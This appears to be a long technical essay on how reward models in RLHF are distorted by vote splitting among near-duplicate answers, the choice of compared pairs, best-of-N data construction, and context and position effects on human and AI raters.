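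*Stop Relying on No-Choice and Do not Repeat the Moves* (2024) describes rank breaking, the usual way to convert such choices into pairs. If a rater chooses a from a, b and c, the choice is recorded as a win for a over b and a win for a over c. In the same example, for every 100 raters, the 30 who chose y1 each supply a win for y1 over y3, and the 40 who chose y3 each supply a win for y3 over y1. The 30 who chose y2 supply nothing about this pair, although all of them prefer y1 to y3. The Bradley–Terry margin for y3 over y1 is again ln(40/30) = ln(4/3). Pairing the favourite with one loser picked at random gives the same margin from half as many pairs.

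The order can also reverse in the two-type model of Xu and colleagues, where the favourite beats every sample of the other kind in the set. A win for the popular kind therefore produces few useful pairs when the set contains few samples of the other kind. Counting these pairs shows that the order reverses whenever p is below F(ζ), the same condition as for the softmax fit. The choices don't record what y2's supporters think of y1 and y3, and rearranging the favourites cannot restore that information.

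Full rankings contain that information. Thirty per cent of raters give each of the orders y1, y2, y3 and y2, y1, y3, and 20% give each of y3, y1, y2 and y3, y2, y1. Splitting every ranking into all its pairs puts y1 above y3 for 60% of raters. The other pairs are consistent with this, so the fitted margin is ln(2/3), which is correct.

The Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of softmax choices, gives something else. Write w for exp(r(y3) − r(y1)). A ranking with y3 last has probability 1/(2 + w) × 1/(1 + w), and one with y3 first has probability w/(2 + w) × 1/2. Leaving out a constant, the average log probability of the rankings is

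0.4 ln w − ln(2 + w) − 0.6 ln(1 + w)

This is greatest at w = 1/2, so the margin is ln(1/2), about −0.69.

| What raters report | Method of fitting | Score of y3 minus y1 | Implied share preferring y3 to y1 (true share 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite only | Softmax | ln(4/3) = 0.29 | 57% |
| Favourite only | Favourite paired with each loser | ln(4/3) = 0.29 | 57% |
| Full ranking | Plackett–Luce | ln(1/2) = −0.69 | 33% |
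| Full ranking | All pairs | ln(2/3) = −0.41 | 40% |

Plackett–Luce gets the order right here but exaggerates the gap. A rater who ranks y3 first chooses it only once, but a rater who ranks it last passes over it twice, once for each rival, and the model counts both as separate evidence against it. Having near-copies therefore helps a sample under Plackett–Luce but hurts it when raters name only a favourite.

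That help can also reverse the order. If 45% of raters liked y1 and y2 and 55% liked y3, the Plackett–Luce fit would still put y1 slightly ahead of y3. With eight near-copies of y1 and a single y3, y1 would come out ahead even if only one rater in three liked it.

### Was InstructGPT's method sound?

Ouyang and colleagues split full rankings into all their pairs, which is the only method in the table that near-copies do not distort. Each pair records which of two samples the rater prefers, however many similar samples are in the list. This mattered because most of the samples came from similar versions of the same model, which probably produced many answers with nearly the same content. The method does depend on raters judging each pair in a list of nine as they would judge it alone.

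The interface encouraged raters to mark a tie when two answers seemed about equally good, and the researchers dropped tied pairs before training. Dropping ties does no harm in the example above, because only the pair y1 and y2 would disappear, but it can exaggerate a margin elsewhere. Suppose that of 100 raters, 90 call two answers equal, eight prefer A and two prefer B. Without the ties, the votes favor A by four to one, the same as if 80 raters had preferred A and 20 had preferred B.

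A ranking also yields less information than its number of pairs suggests. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) notes that under Plackett–Luce, a ranking of K samples supplies only K/2 independent comparisons, rounded down. A ranking of nine has 36 pairs but supplies only four independent ones. OpenAI divided the loss for each ranking by its number of pairs, so a ranking of nine counted for no more in training than a ranking of four. The method also saved computation, since the reward model had to process each answer only once for all its pairs.

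Nine samples may be too many for a person to rank well. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) cites earlier research on the limits of human information processing, including a recommendation to compare no more than seven options. Errors from tired or overloaded raters would affect every method that uses full rankings.

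### Does a more efficient fit help?

Zhu and colleagues instead favor Plackett–Luce over pairs. They studied rankings of K samples, assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that raters follow the Plackett–Luce model. They proved that fitting Plackett–Luce and splitting the rankings into pairs both converge on the true weights, with an error roughly proportional to √(d/n) for n rankings. With enough data, the Plackett–Luce fit is more precise because it uses the probability of the whole ranking, while the split treats overlapping pairs as independent observations.

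Their simulations, which used sets of four and nine samples and up to 500 rankings, agreed with this. Both estimates converged, but the Plackett–Luce fit had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger for sets of nine.

These results depend on the raters following Plackett–Luce. When they do, as *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (2023) explains, every pair within a ranking follows the Bradley–Terry model, so splitting the ranking into pairs loses only the dependence between them. The raters in the four-way example do not follow Plackett–Luce, and the more precise method converges to a margin of −0.69 instead of the correct −0.41. More data reduces the variance of this estimate but does not correct the error. The gain in precision is also modest by some measures. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) found comparable error bounds for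 the two approaches when raters supply full rankings. Where a set is likely to contain near-copies, the robustness of pairs seems worth some loss of precision.

With either fit, low average error does not guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues constructed a four-action problem where a policy that always takes the highest-scoring action loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons it has. A cautious policy, which lowers the scores of actions that the comparisons cover poorly, has a loss that shrinks towards zero as comparisons are added.

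Partial rankings can also distort the learned reward, even when Plackett–Luce is true. If raters name only their favourite, pairing it with each loser is sound, as *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) shows for choices that follow Luce's model. But according to *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016), taking every pair implied by a partial ordering and weighting the pairs equally can leave an error that infinite data does not remove. Suppose sample A should beat each of two equally good rivals with odds of three to one, and raters name only the worst of the three. Under Plackett–Luce, they name A 10% of the time and each rival 45% of the time. Recording the named sample as losing to both others gives A odds of 4.5 to one against each rival.

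Softmax models for larger sets remain in use. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites the early Starling chatbots as models trained with a Plackett–Luce loss. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) extends its theory to raters who name one favourite among K answers, the format most exposed to vote splitting. In robotics, *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) trains reward models on rankings from an AI model that can interpret images. Its objection to splitting rankings into pairs is that this loses their joint structure, but that structure misleads Plackett–Luce when the set contains near-copies.

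Even when raters see only two samples at a time, other samples in the dataset can affect which one the learned reward favours. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) describes a simulation in which RLHF favoured option B over option R when these were the only options, in line with the majority. Once the data included a third option, G, the policy put almost all its probability on R. One possible cause is that each sample gets a single score, which has to account for its results against all its rivals. Suppose B beats R 55% of the time and G 60% of the time, while R beats G 90% of the time. If all three pairs appear equally often, the Bradley–Terry model orders samples by their total wins, and R ranks first because it beats G so often.

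### Can a better choice model repair the error?

Economists who study travel met the bus problem long ago, and their standard response is the nested logit model. Bierlaire, in *Nested logit*, uses the red and blue buses to introduce it to students. The analyst sorts similar options into groups called nests, and *Globally Optimal Estimation of Nested Logit Models* (2026) explains that one can read the model as a choice in two stages, first of a nest and then of an option inside it. In a common version, the value of a nest is

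λ × ln [sum of exp(r ÷ λ) over the samples in the nest]

People choose between nests by softmax on these values, and within a nest by softmax on r ÷ λ. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the samples in a nest count as separate options. At λ = 1, the model is the ordinary softmax. As λ approaches zero, a nest becomes worth only as much as its best sample, so a duplicate adds nothing.

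Put y1 and y2 in one nest and y3 in another, and suppose raters name only a favourite. The model fits the observed shares of 30%, 30% and 40% when

r(y3) − r(y1) = λ ln 2 − ln 1.5

With λ = 1 this is the reversed margin, ln(4/3), and as λ approaches zero it becomes the correct one, ln(2/3). The sign changes at a λ of about 0.58. Every value of λ fits the choices perfectly, so if raters only ever see these three samples together, the data cannot show whether y1 or y3 should score higher. Estimating λ requires questions in which the number of similar samples varies. Questions showing only y1 and y3 would work, but a designer with enough of those could have trained on pairs instead.

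Somebody also has to decide which samples belong in the same nest. *Learning Structure in Nested Logit Models* (2020) notes that this choice affects the estimates, and proposes learning the nests from the data. That is more practical for a few means of transport than for chatbot answers, most of which appear in the data only once. According to *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit* (2021), similarity is also all or nothing in this model, and IIA still holds between samples in the same nest. Two chatbot answers might give the same facts in different tones, while a third has the tone of one but different facts. It is hard to see which nests would suit all three.

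A mixed choice model puts the structure in the raters instead. It supposes that there are several types of rater, each with its own scores, and averages their softmax choices:

P(x | S) = sum over types of [share of that type × exp(r(x) for that type) ÷ sum of exp(r) for that type over S]

With one type of rater that strongly prefers y1 and y2 and another that strongly prefers y3, this model reproduces the 30%, 30% and 40% shares without any reversal. It also correctly predicts that y1 would beat y3 60% of the time if y2 were absent. The designer doesn't have to specify which samples are similar, because the model treats samples as similar when the same raters like them.

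Rater types are hard to identify from votes on pairs alone. Suppose y1 beats y3 in 60% of direct comparisons. This could mean that 60% of raters always prefer y1, or that every rater prefers y1 with probability 0.6. Adding y2, an equivalent of y1, separates the two explanations. If raters have fixed types, y3 keeps its 40% share, but if every rater follows the same softmax rule, y3's share falls to 25%. Comparing votes on pairs with votes on larger sets therefore directly tests whether IIA holds.

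*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a general result that pairwise preferences alone cannot identify hidden types of rater, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes similar work by Chidambaram and colleagues, who argue for three-way or otherwise richer feedback and jointly estimate the types and a policy for each. So although pairs protect a single-score model from vote splitting, a mixed model needs the larger sets that can mislead a single-score model.

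Records of who gave each label would help, but *Choice Set Optimization Under Discrete Choice Models of Group Decisions* (2020) notes that choice data often contains only one choice per person. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that without information about the raters, a broad class of methods, including ordinary reward-model training, cannot reliably estimate from pairwise labels how much margins vary from rater to rater, however large the dataset. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) suggests that forced choices may also hide raters who have no preference. A 60 to 40 split could then come from a small group with firm opinions and a large group picking at random.

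Replacing people with a single AI rater may not make one set of scores sufficient. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether language models' choices fit a single underlying order with random noise. If they did, and A usually beat B and B usually beat C, then A should beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C. Every tested combination of language model and dataset broke this rule more often than noise could explain, and several underlying orders predicted the choices better than one. A mixed model may therefore suit even data from one AI rater, though recording who gave each label would not help separate the types.

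## How does the selection of samples to compare shape the reward?

In the earlier example with options B, R and G, raters preferred B to R 55% of the time, B to G 60% and R to G 90%. The Bradley–Terry model put R first only because all three pairs appeared equally often. Showing raters B and R together more often changes the order.

| Comparisons of B with R, for every one of B with G and one of R with G | Fitted score of B minus R |
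|---|---|
| 1 | −0.29 |
| 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.14 |

The raters' opinions are the same in every row. The designer's choice of pairs decides which option the policy learns to produce.

### What a set of comparisons encodes

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the finished dataset instead of an assumption about how raters choose. For any two samples y and y′ that meet in the data, the entries give a win rate:

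P(y chosen, y′ rejected) ÷ [P(y chosen, y′ rejected) + P(y′ chosen, y rejected)]

One score per sample can reproduce all the win rates only if each sample has a positive number h(y) such that the odds of y beating y′ always equal h(y) ÷ h(y′). The score is then ln h(y). In the example, the odds of B beating R are 55 to 45, or 1.22, and the odds of R beating G are 9. The odds of B beating G would have to be 1.22 × 9 = 11, but they are 1.5, so no set of scores fits all three win rates.

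One way of collecting data guarantees a fit. If the chosen samples come from one distribution, p₊, and the rejected samples come independently from another, p₋, then the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly, with the score

r(y) = ln[p₊(y) ÷ p₋(y)]

plus a constant for each prompt. A sample scores well if it turns up more often among the chosen samples than among the rejected ones, whatever the reason.

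Some developers build preference data by pairing answers from a stronger and a weaker language model. Suppose a developer always marks the stronger model's answer as the winner, and the answers differ only in that 60% of the stronger model's contain a bulleted list, compared with 20% of the weaker model's. A reward model trained on these pairs then scores an answer with a list higher by ln 6, or about 1.79. It predicts that an answer with a list beats one without a list six times in seven, although nobody has expressed a preference for lists.

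The chosen and rejected samples aren't independent when someone writes the chosen one by editing the rejected one. Pukdee and colleagues treat this dependence as a warning that a single score may not fit the data, though they expect independence to be hard to test on text.

When no set of scores fits the data exactly, training finds the scores whose predicted win rates come closest to those in the data. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and averages it over all pairs, weighting each pair by how often it appears. The scores of B and R therefore depend on how often the two are compared. If a single set of scores does fit, the weights don't affect the result once there is enough data. Scores can fail to fit because raters disagree, and *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that uneven attention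 is another cause.

Pukdee and colleagues checked this with two artificial datasets that had the same best-fitting scores. A single score could represent the win rates in the first dataset but not in the second. With about 131,000 comparisons, the learned scores came close to the target in both, but the predicted win rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points in the first and 6.6 in the second. More data would not remove the part of the error that comes from a single score being unable to represent the win rates.

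### Margin and connectivity

Even when a single score fits, a reward model trained on limited data will get some margins wrong. It still ranks a pair correctly if the error is smaller than the true margin, so pairs with large margins are easier to rank. The error depends partly on connectivity, which measures how well the training pairs cover the differences that matter when the reward model is used.

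To define connectivity, take two reward functions that the model could represent and measure how far apart their margins are, first on the training pairs and then on the pairs in the intended use. Connectivity is the smallest possible ratio between the two measurements:

smallest value of [mean squared difference on training pairs ÷ mean squared difference on pairs in use]

If it is close to zero, two reward functions can agree on almost all the training data and still disagree about the pairs that matter.

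Suppose raters make 1,000 comparisons among four about equally good answers, A, B, C and D. If the designer divides the comparisons evenly among the pairs A–B, B–C and C–D, the estimated gap between A and D has a standard error of about 0.19. If A–B and C–D get 495 comparisons each and B–C gets ten, the standard error is about 0.65, because only ten comparisons link A and B to C and D. Hamilton and colleagues' condition for finite scores requires that such links exist, and connectivity measures how strong they are.

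Pukdee and colleagues tested both properties on artificial data with 16 items and a known true score. When they widened the smallest gaps by spacing the scores more evenly, keeping their order the same, a reward model learned the order from fewer comparisons. The advantage shrank as the data grew. They also varied the quality of the rejected samples. Using mostly very bad or mostly very good ones lowered both connectivity and accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy.

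They then trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. An existing reward model supplied the correct answers for the test.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
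| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than the two datasets that emphasise safety, despite its smaller margins, and connectivity may explain this. But there are only four datasets, and they differ in more than margin and connectivity. PKU-SafeRLHF also did slightly better than HH-RLHF, despite having a smaller margin and much lower connectivity.

Sun and colleagues advise comparing answers fairly close in quality when the goal is to measure the size of a margin. This is compatible with using large margins, which help get the order right. Designers also can't know the true margins in advance, since the data are collected to estimate them.

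A dataset can also link samples through shared text. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, had a language model generate a tree of answers, in which several answers share an opening and then diverge. The rater compared complete answers from the same tree. According to their theory, the shared openings can make the learned reward less uncertain for the same number of comparisons. On three language tasks, the method won an average of 65% of the time against the alternatives.

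### Pairing the best of N samples

A common method is to generate N samples for a prompt and ask a rater to pick the best as the chosen sample. The rejected sample is either one of the others picked at random (best-vs-random) or the worst of them (best-vs-worst). With N = 2, both options give an ordinary pair. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyzes what a reward model learns from such data, assuming that the samples have a true order of quality and that the rater never gets it wrong.

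The mathematics is simplest if the rejected sample is a fresh draw from the policy, independent of the N candidates, because the log-ratio formula then applies. Write F for a sample's quality quantile, meaning the share of the policy's output that is worse, and assume that quality varies continuously, so there are no ties. A sample is the best of N only if the other N − 1 are all worse, which has probability F^(N−1). It therefore appears as the chosen sample N × F^(N−1) times as often as the policy produces it. It appears as the rejected sample exactly as often as the policy produces it. Taking the log of the ratio gives a score of ln N + (N − 1) ln F, so the gap between two samples is

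(N − 1) ln(F₁ ÷ F₂)

If the rejected sample is instead the worst of a second, separate batch of N, the gap becomes

(N − 1) [ln(F₁ ÷ F₂) + ln((1 − F₂) ÷ (1 − F₁))]

Take one sample that is better than 90% of the policy's output and another that is better than 50%.

| N | Gap when the rejected sample is a separate random draw | Gap when it is the worst of a separate batch |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | 2.20 |
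| 4 | 1.76 | 6.59 |
| 16 | 8.8 | 33.0 |

Each sample's true value is the same in every row. Pukdee and colleagues prove that for a finite set of possible samples, the gap also grows in proportion to N, apart from a bounded term. The scores rank the samples correctly, but their size depends on how the designer built the dataset.

The size matters once a policy trains on the reward. Suppose the starting model generated the samples and the rejected ones are separate random draws. With a drift penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each sample's starting probability by F^((N−1)/β), up to a constant. At β = 1, this policy exactly matches best-of-N sampling. At β = 0.02, the value OpenAI used for InstructGPT, data built with N = 2 would train the policy towards the best of 51 samples, and data built with N = 16 towards the best of 751. A designer who raises N should therefore reconsider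 β.

The gap also grows when more of the policy's output falls between the two samples in quality, because their quantiles move apart. It depends on where the samples rank, too. At N = 2 with a random rejected sample, quantiles of 0.10 and 0.05 give a gap of 0.69, while quantiles of 0.95 and 0.90 give only 0.05, although 5% of the output lies between the two samples in both cases. The reward therefore separates the best samples least, and a well-trained policy has to choose mostly among those. If the rejected sample is instead the worst of the batch, both gaps are 0.75.

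In the recipes developers use, both samples come from the same batch, so the chosen one is always better. Because the labels are unanimous, the margins grow until something limits them. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, for a reward model with bounded scores and large N, best-vs-random data lead to nearly the same margins as data in which the rejected sample is drawn separately. The mean squared difference is at most a constant divided by N − 1. This is because a separate draw beats the best of N only once in N + 1 times, so with large N the labels are almost the same. For best-vs-worst data, the difference between using one batch and using separate batches shrinks exponentially as N grows. The results are least informative for small N. At N = 2, an error-free rater would push the margin in the table as high as the model allows, well beyond 0.59.

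### How large should N be?

Raising N widens the margins, which makes the order easier to learn, but it also narrows the range of comparisons. As N grows, nearly every best-vs-worst comparison is between the policy's very best output and its very worst. Both samples in a pair come from the worse half of the policy's output only if all N candidates do, which happens for 25% of pairs at N = 2, 6% at N = 4 and about one pair in 65,000 at N = 16. With so few such pairs, the reward model learns very little about which of two poor samples is better, the same gap that McKinney and colleagues suspected when newly trained runners failed.

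Pukdee and colleagues conclude that N should be large when labels are scarce and small when they are plentiful. In their artificial task, larger N did better with few pairs. With about 8,000 pairs or more, N = 2 was at least as accurate as any larger N, and with about 131,000 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to ten percentage points.

The test on real text supported only part of this. It used UltraFeedback prompts, answers from the language model Llama 3.1 8B, and an existing reward model as the rater. With few pairs, larger N again helped, and best-vs-worst did better than best-vs-random. The differences faded with more pairs, but small N never overtook large N. Training on 2,048 pairs at N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs at N = 2, although the N = 2 setup needed half as many generated answers. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that connectivity may matter less here because the test did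 not cover all possible pairs evenly.

The case for large N also depends on how one counts labels. A rater needs N − 1 pairwise judgments to find the best of N samples in a knockout tournament, not the roughly log₂ N that Pukdee and colleagues give, which is the number of rounds. At N = 16, the 2,048 pairs would take 30,720 judgments, against 8,192 for the larger dataset at N = 2. Large N saves human effort only if a person can pick the best of many samples at a glance, which is more plausible for images than for long answers. If raters disagree, pairing a favourite with a random loser also brings back the vote splitting that near-copies cause.

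Changing which samples enter the batch can help too. Pukdee and colleagues altered the mix of answers before building 512 best-vs-random pairs at N = 4. For safety, where the aim was to tell harmful answers from acceptable ones, adding lower-scoring answers improved accuracy, while adding high-scoring ones hurt it substantially. For school mathematics, adding high-scoring answers also hurt, but removing middling ones helped. Pukdee and colleagues explain that the model's answers were already strong, so even its middling answers scored well above the typical wrong answer in the test. A designer would have to know where in the score range the important comparisons fall before choosing the mix.

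These experiments measure whether the reward model ranks pairs correctly, which doesn't show how a policy trained on the data would behave. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) trained policies directly on preference pairs. The usual method pairs the highest-scoring of five answers with the lowest-scoring. The paper kept the highest-scoring answer but chose the rejected one by a different rule as the number of answers grew. Performance mostly improved from 5 to 200 answers per prompt, with a slight drop after 100 for one model. So a large batch can be useful even if the rejected answer isn't always the worst one.

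### Near-copies spread across the dataset

Near-copies of a sample can distort the reward even when raters compare only two samples at a time, because each extra copy adds comparisons against that kind of sample. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) give an example in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* with three types of rater who value samples A, B and C differently. Each type follows the Bradley–Terry model, but the combined population does not. Each total below is the sum of a sample's win rates, with a comparison against itself counted as half a win.

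| Sample | Win rate against A | Against B | Against C | Total | Total after adding a copy of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 64% | 45% | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| B | 36% | 50% | 64% | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| C | 55% | 36% | 50% | 1.41 | 1.91 |

B beats C more often than A does, so adding a second copy of C puts B ahead of A, even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. The standard method adds a penalty on large scores, (λ ÷ 2) times the sum of their squares, to keep the scores finite. If every pair is compared equally often, the order still follows the average win rates, so A comes first without the copy and B with it.

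Procaccia and colleagues define the property that the standard method lacks, robustness to approximate clones. A method has this property if, for any set of samples and any tolerance δ, there is some distance ε such that adding a new sample within ε of an existing one changes no existing score by more than δ and gives the new sample a score within δ of its neighbour's. The definition applies only when the data show the population's true win rates, because otherwise comparisons with a near-copy could supply useful new information.

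Designers can merge exact copies before training. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that language models naturally produce answers that differ slightly but say the same thing, and that these are harder to handle.

The proposed fix weights each sample by the share of the space of possible samples that lies closer to it than to any other sample in the data. The training loss multiplies each comparison by the weights of both samples, and each sample's squared-score penalty by that sample's weight. Near-copies share a region of the space, so they also share its weight. In the example, A stays ahead of B if C and its copy each get half of C's old weight.

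Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weighting with samples at three corners of a square, weighted 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Placing a fourth sample near the third gives those two a combined weight of 0.42, while the others fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. They also prove that the weighted method is robust to approximate clones, provided that every rater's reward changes gradually with distance.

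They tried both methods on descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and also played three types of rater, with the same pattern of tastes as in the example. One dataset of 1,000 comparisons used the three topics, and a second of the same size added restaurants, a near-copy of food. The standard method scored romance highest on the first dataset and art highest on the second. The weighted method gave each topic about the same score on both.

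This shows that a trained neural network can make the predicted error and that the weights can prevent it. Procaccia and colleagues chose the case to make the problem visible and don't estimate how often near-copies change a reward in practice. They note that ordinary answers to the same prompt might not divide so sharply into topics.

The method depends on a good measure of distance. In the Paris study, distance came from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Two medical answers that differ only in the dose could have similar embeddings, even though any informed rater would strongly prefer the correct one. The theory also assumes many comparisons of every pair, but a chatbot answer usually appears in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar answers and pooling their comparisons, but then the result depends on the grouping.

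Someone must also decide what counts as a possible sample. The Paris study used a cube in embedding space and estimated the weights from 100,000 random points, many of which may not correspond to any sensible answer. A second space, closer to the observed answers, gave similar results. In either space, a strange answer could receive a large weight just because it is far from all the others.

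## Does a rater's judgment of one sample depend on the samples beside it?

Near-copies and a poor choice of pairs can distort the reward even if every rater has a fixed opinion of each sample. But psychologists have found that opinions often shift with the alternatives. A context effect is a change in someone's preference between two options caused by what else is on offer. Most of the evidence for context effects comes from people choosing products, while the evidence on AI text is newer and comes largely from AI raters.

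### Decoys

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, gave 153 business students choices among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera film and television sets. The students knew only two facts about each option. One set of beers looked like this:

| Beer | Price of a six-pack | Quality out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | $1.80 | 50 |
| Competitor | $2.60 | 70 |
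| Decoy | $1.80 | 40 |

Students chose between two options, a cheaper one (the target) and a better one (the competitor), and either was a sensible choice. A third option, the decoy, cost as much as the target and was worse, so nobody had a reason to buy it, but it was still cheaper than the competitor. Adding decoys raised the share of students who chose the target by 9.2 percentage points on average, although hardly anyone chose the decoy. Psychologists call this the attraction effect.

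Decoys that did even worse than the target on its weak point, like the one above, added 13 points, while decoys that fell short only on its strong point, such as a beer of quality 50 for $2.20, added 4. The effect was also smaller when the same people chose twice. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the target's share was 53%, compared with 56% with them. Huber and colleagues suspect that many students repeated their earlier answers.

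Regularity is the condition that adding an option should never make an existing option more popular. Vote splitting satisfies this condition, because an equally good copy takes votes away from the sample it resembles. A slightly worse copy can violate it by increasing that sample's share of the votes. The nested logit and mixed choice models that deal with near-copies satisfy regularity, so neither can reproduce this increase.

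Suppose a patient asks a chatbot about the side effects of a medicine. Answer A lists eight in 400 words, answer B lists the four most common in 150 words, and answer C lists the same eight as A in 600 words. A is plainly better than C, while B and C are hard to compare. Suppose raters prefer A to B 46% of the time when they see only those two, and 55% of the time when they also see C. Adding C then moves the margin of A over B from −0.16 to 0.20, which reverses the learned order.

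Splitting a ranking into pairs does not remove this error. The data would record that A beat B, but not that the rater also saw C. OpenAI's raters ranked four to nine answers at a time for InstructGPT, so some of their lists may well have included an answer like C.

### Compromises and side-by-side judgments

In the compromise effect, which Itamar Simonson described in 1989, people like an option more when a new one puts it in the middle of the range. This can happen even when no option is clearly worse than another. Suppose raters split evenly between a 150-word answer and a more detailed 400-word answer. Adding an 800-word answer with still more detail could make the 400-word one look like the sensible middle, and more raters would then choose it than the short one.

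For a chatbot, the middle of the range depends on what the policy produces. If training makes answers longer, the middle length rises too, and raters might start to favour lengths they would have rejected at the beginning. This is an extrapolation from shopping experiments, but such a shift would be hard to notice because each round of comparisons would look reasonable by itself.

In a 1996 experiment, Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries, showing them either one dictionary or both. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger one, $27 against $19. People who saw only one dictionary offered more if it was the intact one, $24 against $20. Anyone can recognise a torn cover, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see another dictionary.

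Raters might likewise score an elegant answer with ten references above a clumsy one with twenty when they see each alone, but prefer the clumsy one when they see both. It isn't obvious which result designers should want. Seeing both answers helps raters use information that is hard to interpret alone, such as the number of references. But a chatbot's users normally see one answer, so comparisons may also reward differences that no user would notice.

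### How reliable are these effects?

Researchers have reported attraction effects in monkeys, honeybees and slime moulds, but several experiments with pictures or familiar products have found none. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to settle some of the disagreement in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*. A journal reviewed their plan before they collected the data. About 2,000 people chose among three versions of everyday products such as paper towels and laptops. The decoy favoured one of the two main options (the target) at random, so without an attraction effect people would have chosen the target and the other main option equally often. They chose the target about 1.5 times as often as the other.

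The experiment had 24 conditions, which varied the order of the options, the layout of the table and whether people saw numbers or bar graphs. The effect was statistically significant in 23 of them. When people didn't choose the decoy, they chose the target 62% of the time with numbers and 58% with graphs. This share was 66% in the order decoy, target, competitor, but only 56% or 57% in the two orders that put the competitor between the target and the decoy. With three products that were new to this experiment, the effect was weaker and reached significance in only 11 conditions, though each of those tests had less data.

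Other failures to find the attraction effect may have a common cause. Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025), in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, argue that many experiments lacked a decoy that was clearly worse than the target but not the competitor. They explain the effect by counting wins in pairwise comparisons. If the target beats the decoy and the other two comparisons are ties, the target has one win and the competitor has none. If the competitor also beats the decoy, each has one win and the decoy makes no difference.

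They tested this explanation with shapes arranged in a triangle, where other researchers had reported a reversed effect. With rectangles, the target beat the decoy only somewhat more clearly than the competitor did, and there was no overall effect. With star shapes designed to widen that difference, the effect was positive. The explanation may not cover every failure to find the effect, since a careful experiment with film titles met the usual conditions and found an effect of almost exactly zero.

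If the tally is right, a hopeless answer should do little harm, because both of the other answers beat it. The risk comes from an answer that is clearly worse than one of the others but hard to compare with the second. The effect may well be weaker for chatbot answers than for beers, because chatbot answers differ in far more than two respects, and Huber and colleagues expected extra dimensions to make a decoy's inferiority harder to recognise.

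*Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, found that the attraction and compromise effects robustly changed how often people chose one option relative to another, but only weakly raised the favoured option's share of all choices. The first result matters more for reward learning, because margins are also relative. Nearly all of the studies arranged the options' attributes in one specific way, so they give little guidance about other kinds of set.

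### The order on the screen

Position alone can influence a choice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people judged four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody gave position as a reason.

Designers can shuffle the samples' positions so that neither sample benefits on average, but position bias still shrinks the fitted margin between them. Suppose A would beat B 75% of the time without the bias, and appearing on the right multiplies a sample's odds of winning by three. A then wins 90% of the time on the right and 50% on the left, or 70% overall. The fitted margin is ln(7/3), about 0.85, instead of 1.10. A still ranks above B, but a pair judged with strong position bias will look closer than a pair with the same true margin judged without it.

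### Human raters judging text

*Peering Through Preferences*, an early study by Hritik Bansal, John Dang and Aditya Grover, collected both ratings and comparisons of the same AI answers. The preferences implied by the ratings disagreed with those from the comparisons about 60% of the time, for both human and AI raters. Some of the disagreement is probably due to ties, since two answers can easily get the same rating. Still, a reward model trained on the ratings would have learned something different from one trained on the comparisons.

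*The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation* (Liu and He, 2024) looks for decoy effects in judgments of credibility, using data from 540 people who searched for information about three Covid-19 treatments and rated web pages from 1 to 5. For some participants, an obviously false page appeared near more convincing misinformation.

The study provides weak evidence for a decoy effect in people. Across all sessions, the obvious falsehood did not significantly raise the ratings of the convincing one. On one topic it did so among people who had opened the false page first, from 3.95 to 4.44. But the study tested several subgroups on each topic, and in another subgroup the rating fell from 3.97 to 3.40.

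None of these studies added a decoy to the answers that human RLHF raters compare, so the size of the attraction effect in real preference data is still unknown. A simple experiment could measure it by having two groups of raters compare the same two answers, with a third answer shown to only one group.

### AI raters judging text

Liu and He gave the same credibility task to nine language models. Decoys raised the ratings of convincing misinformation more widely than they had among people, though not for every model on every topic. The effect was much less common when each query had a fresh prompt than when the prompt still contained the model's earlier queries and ratings. A developer who uses an AI rater could therefore reduce the risk by asking each question in a fresh prompt.

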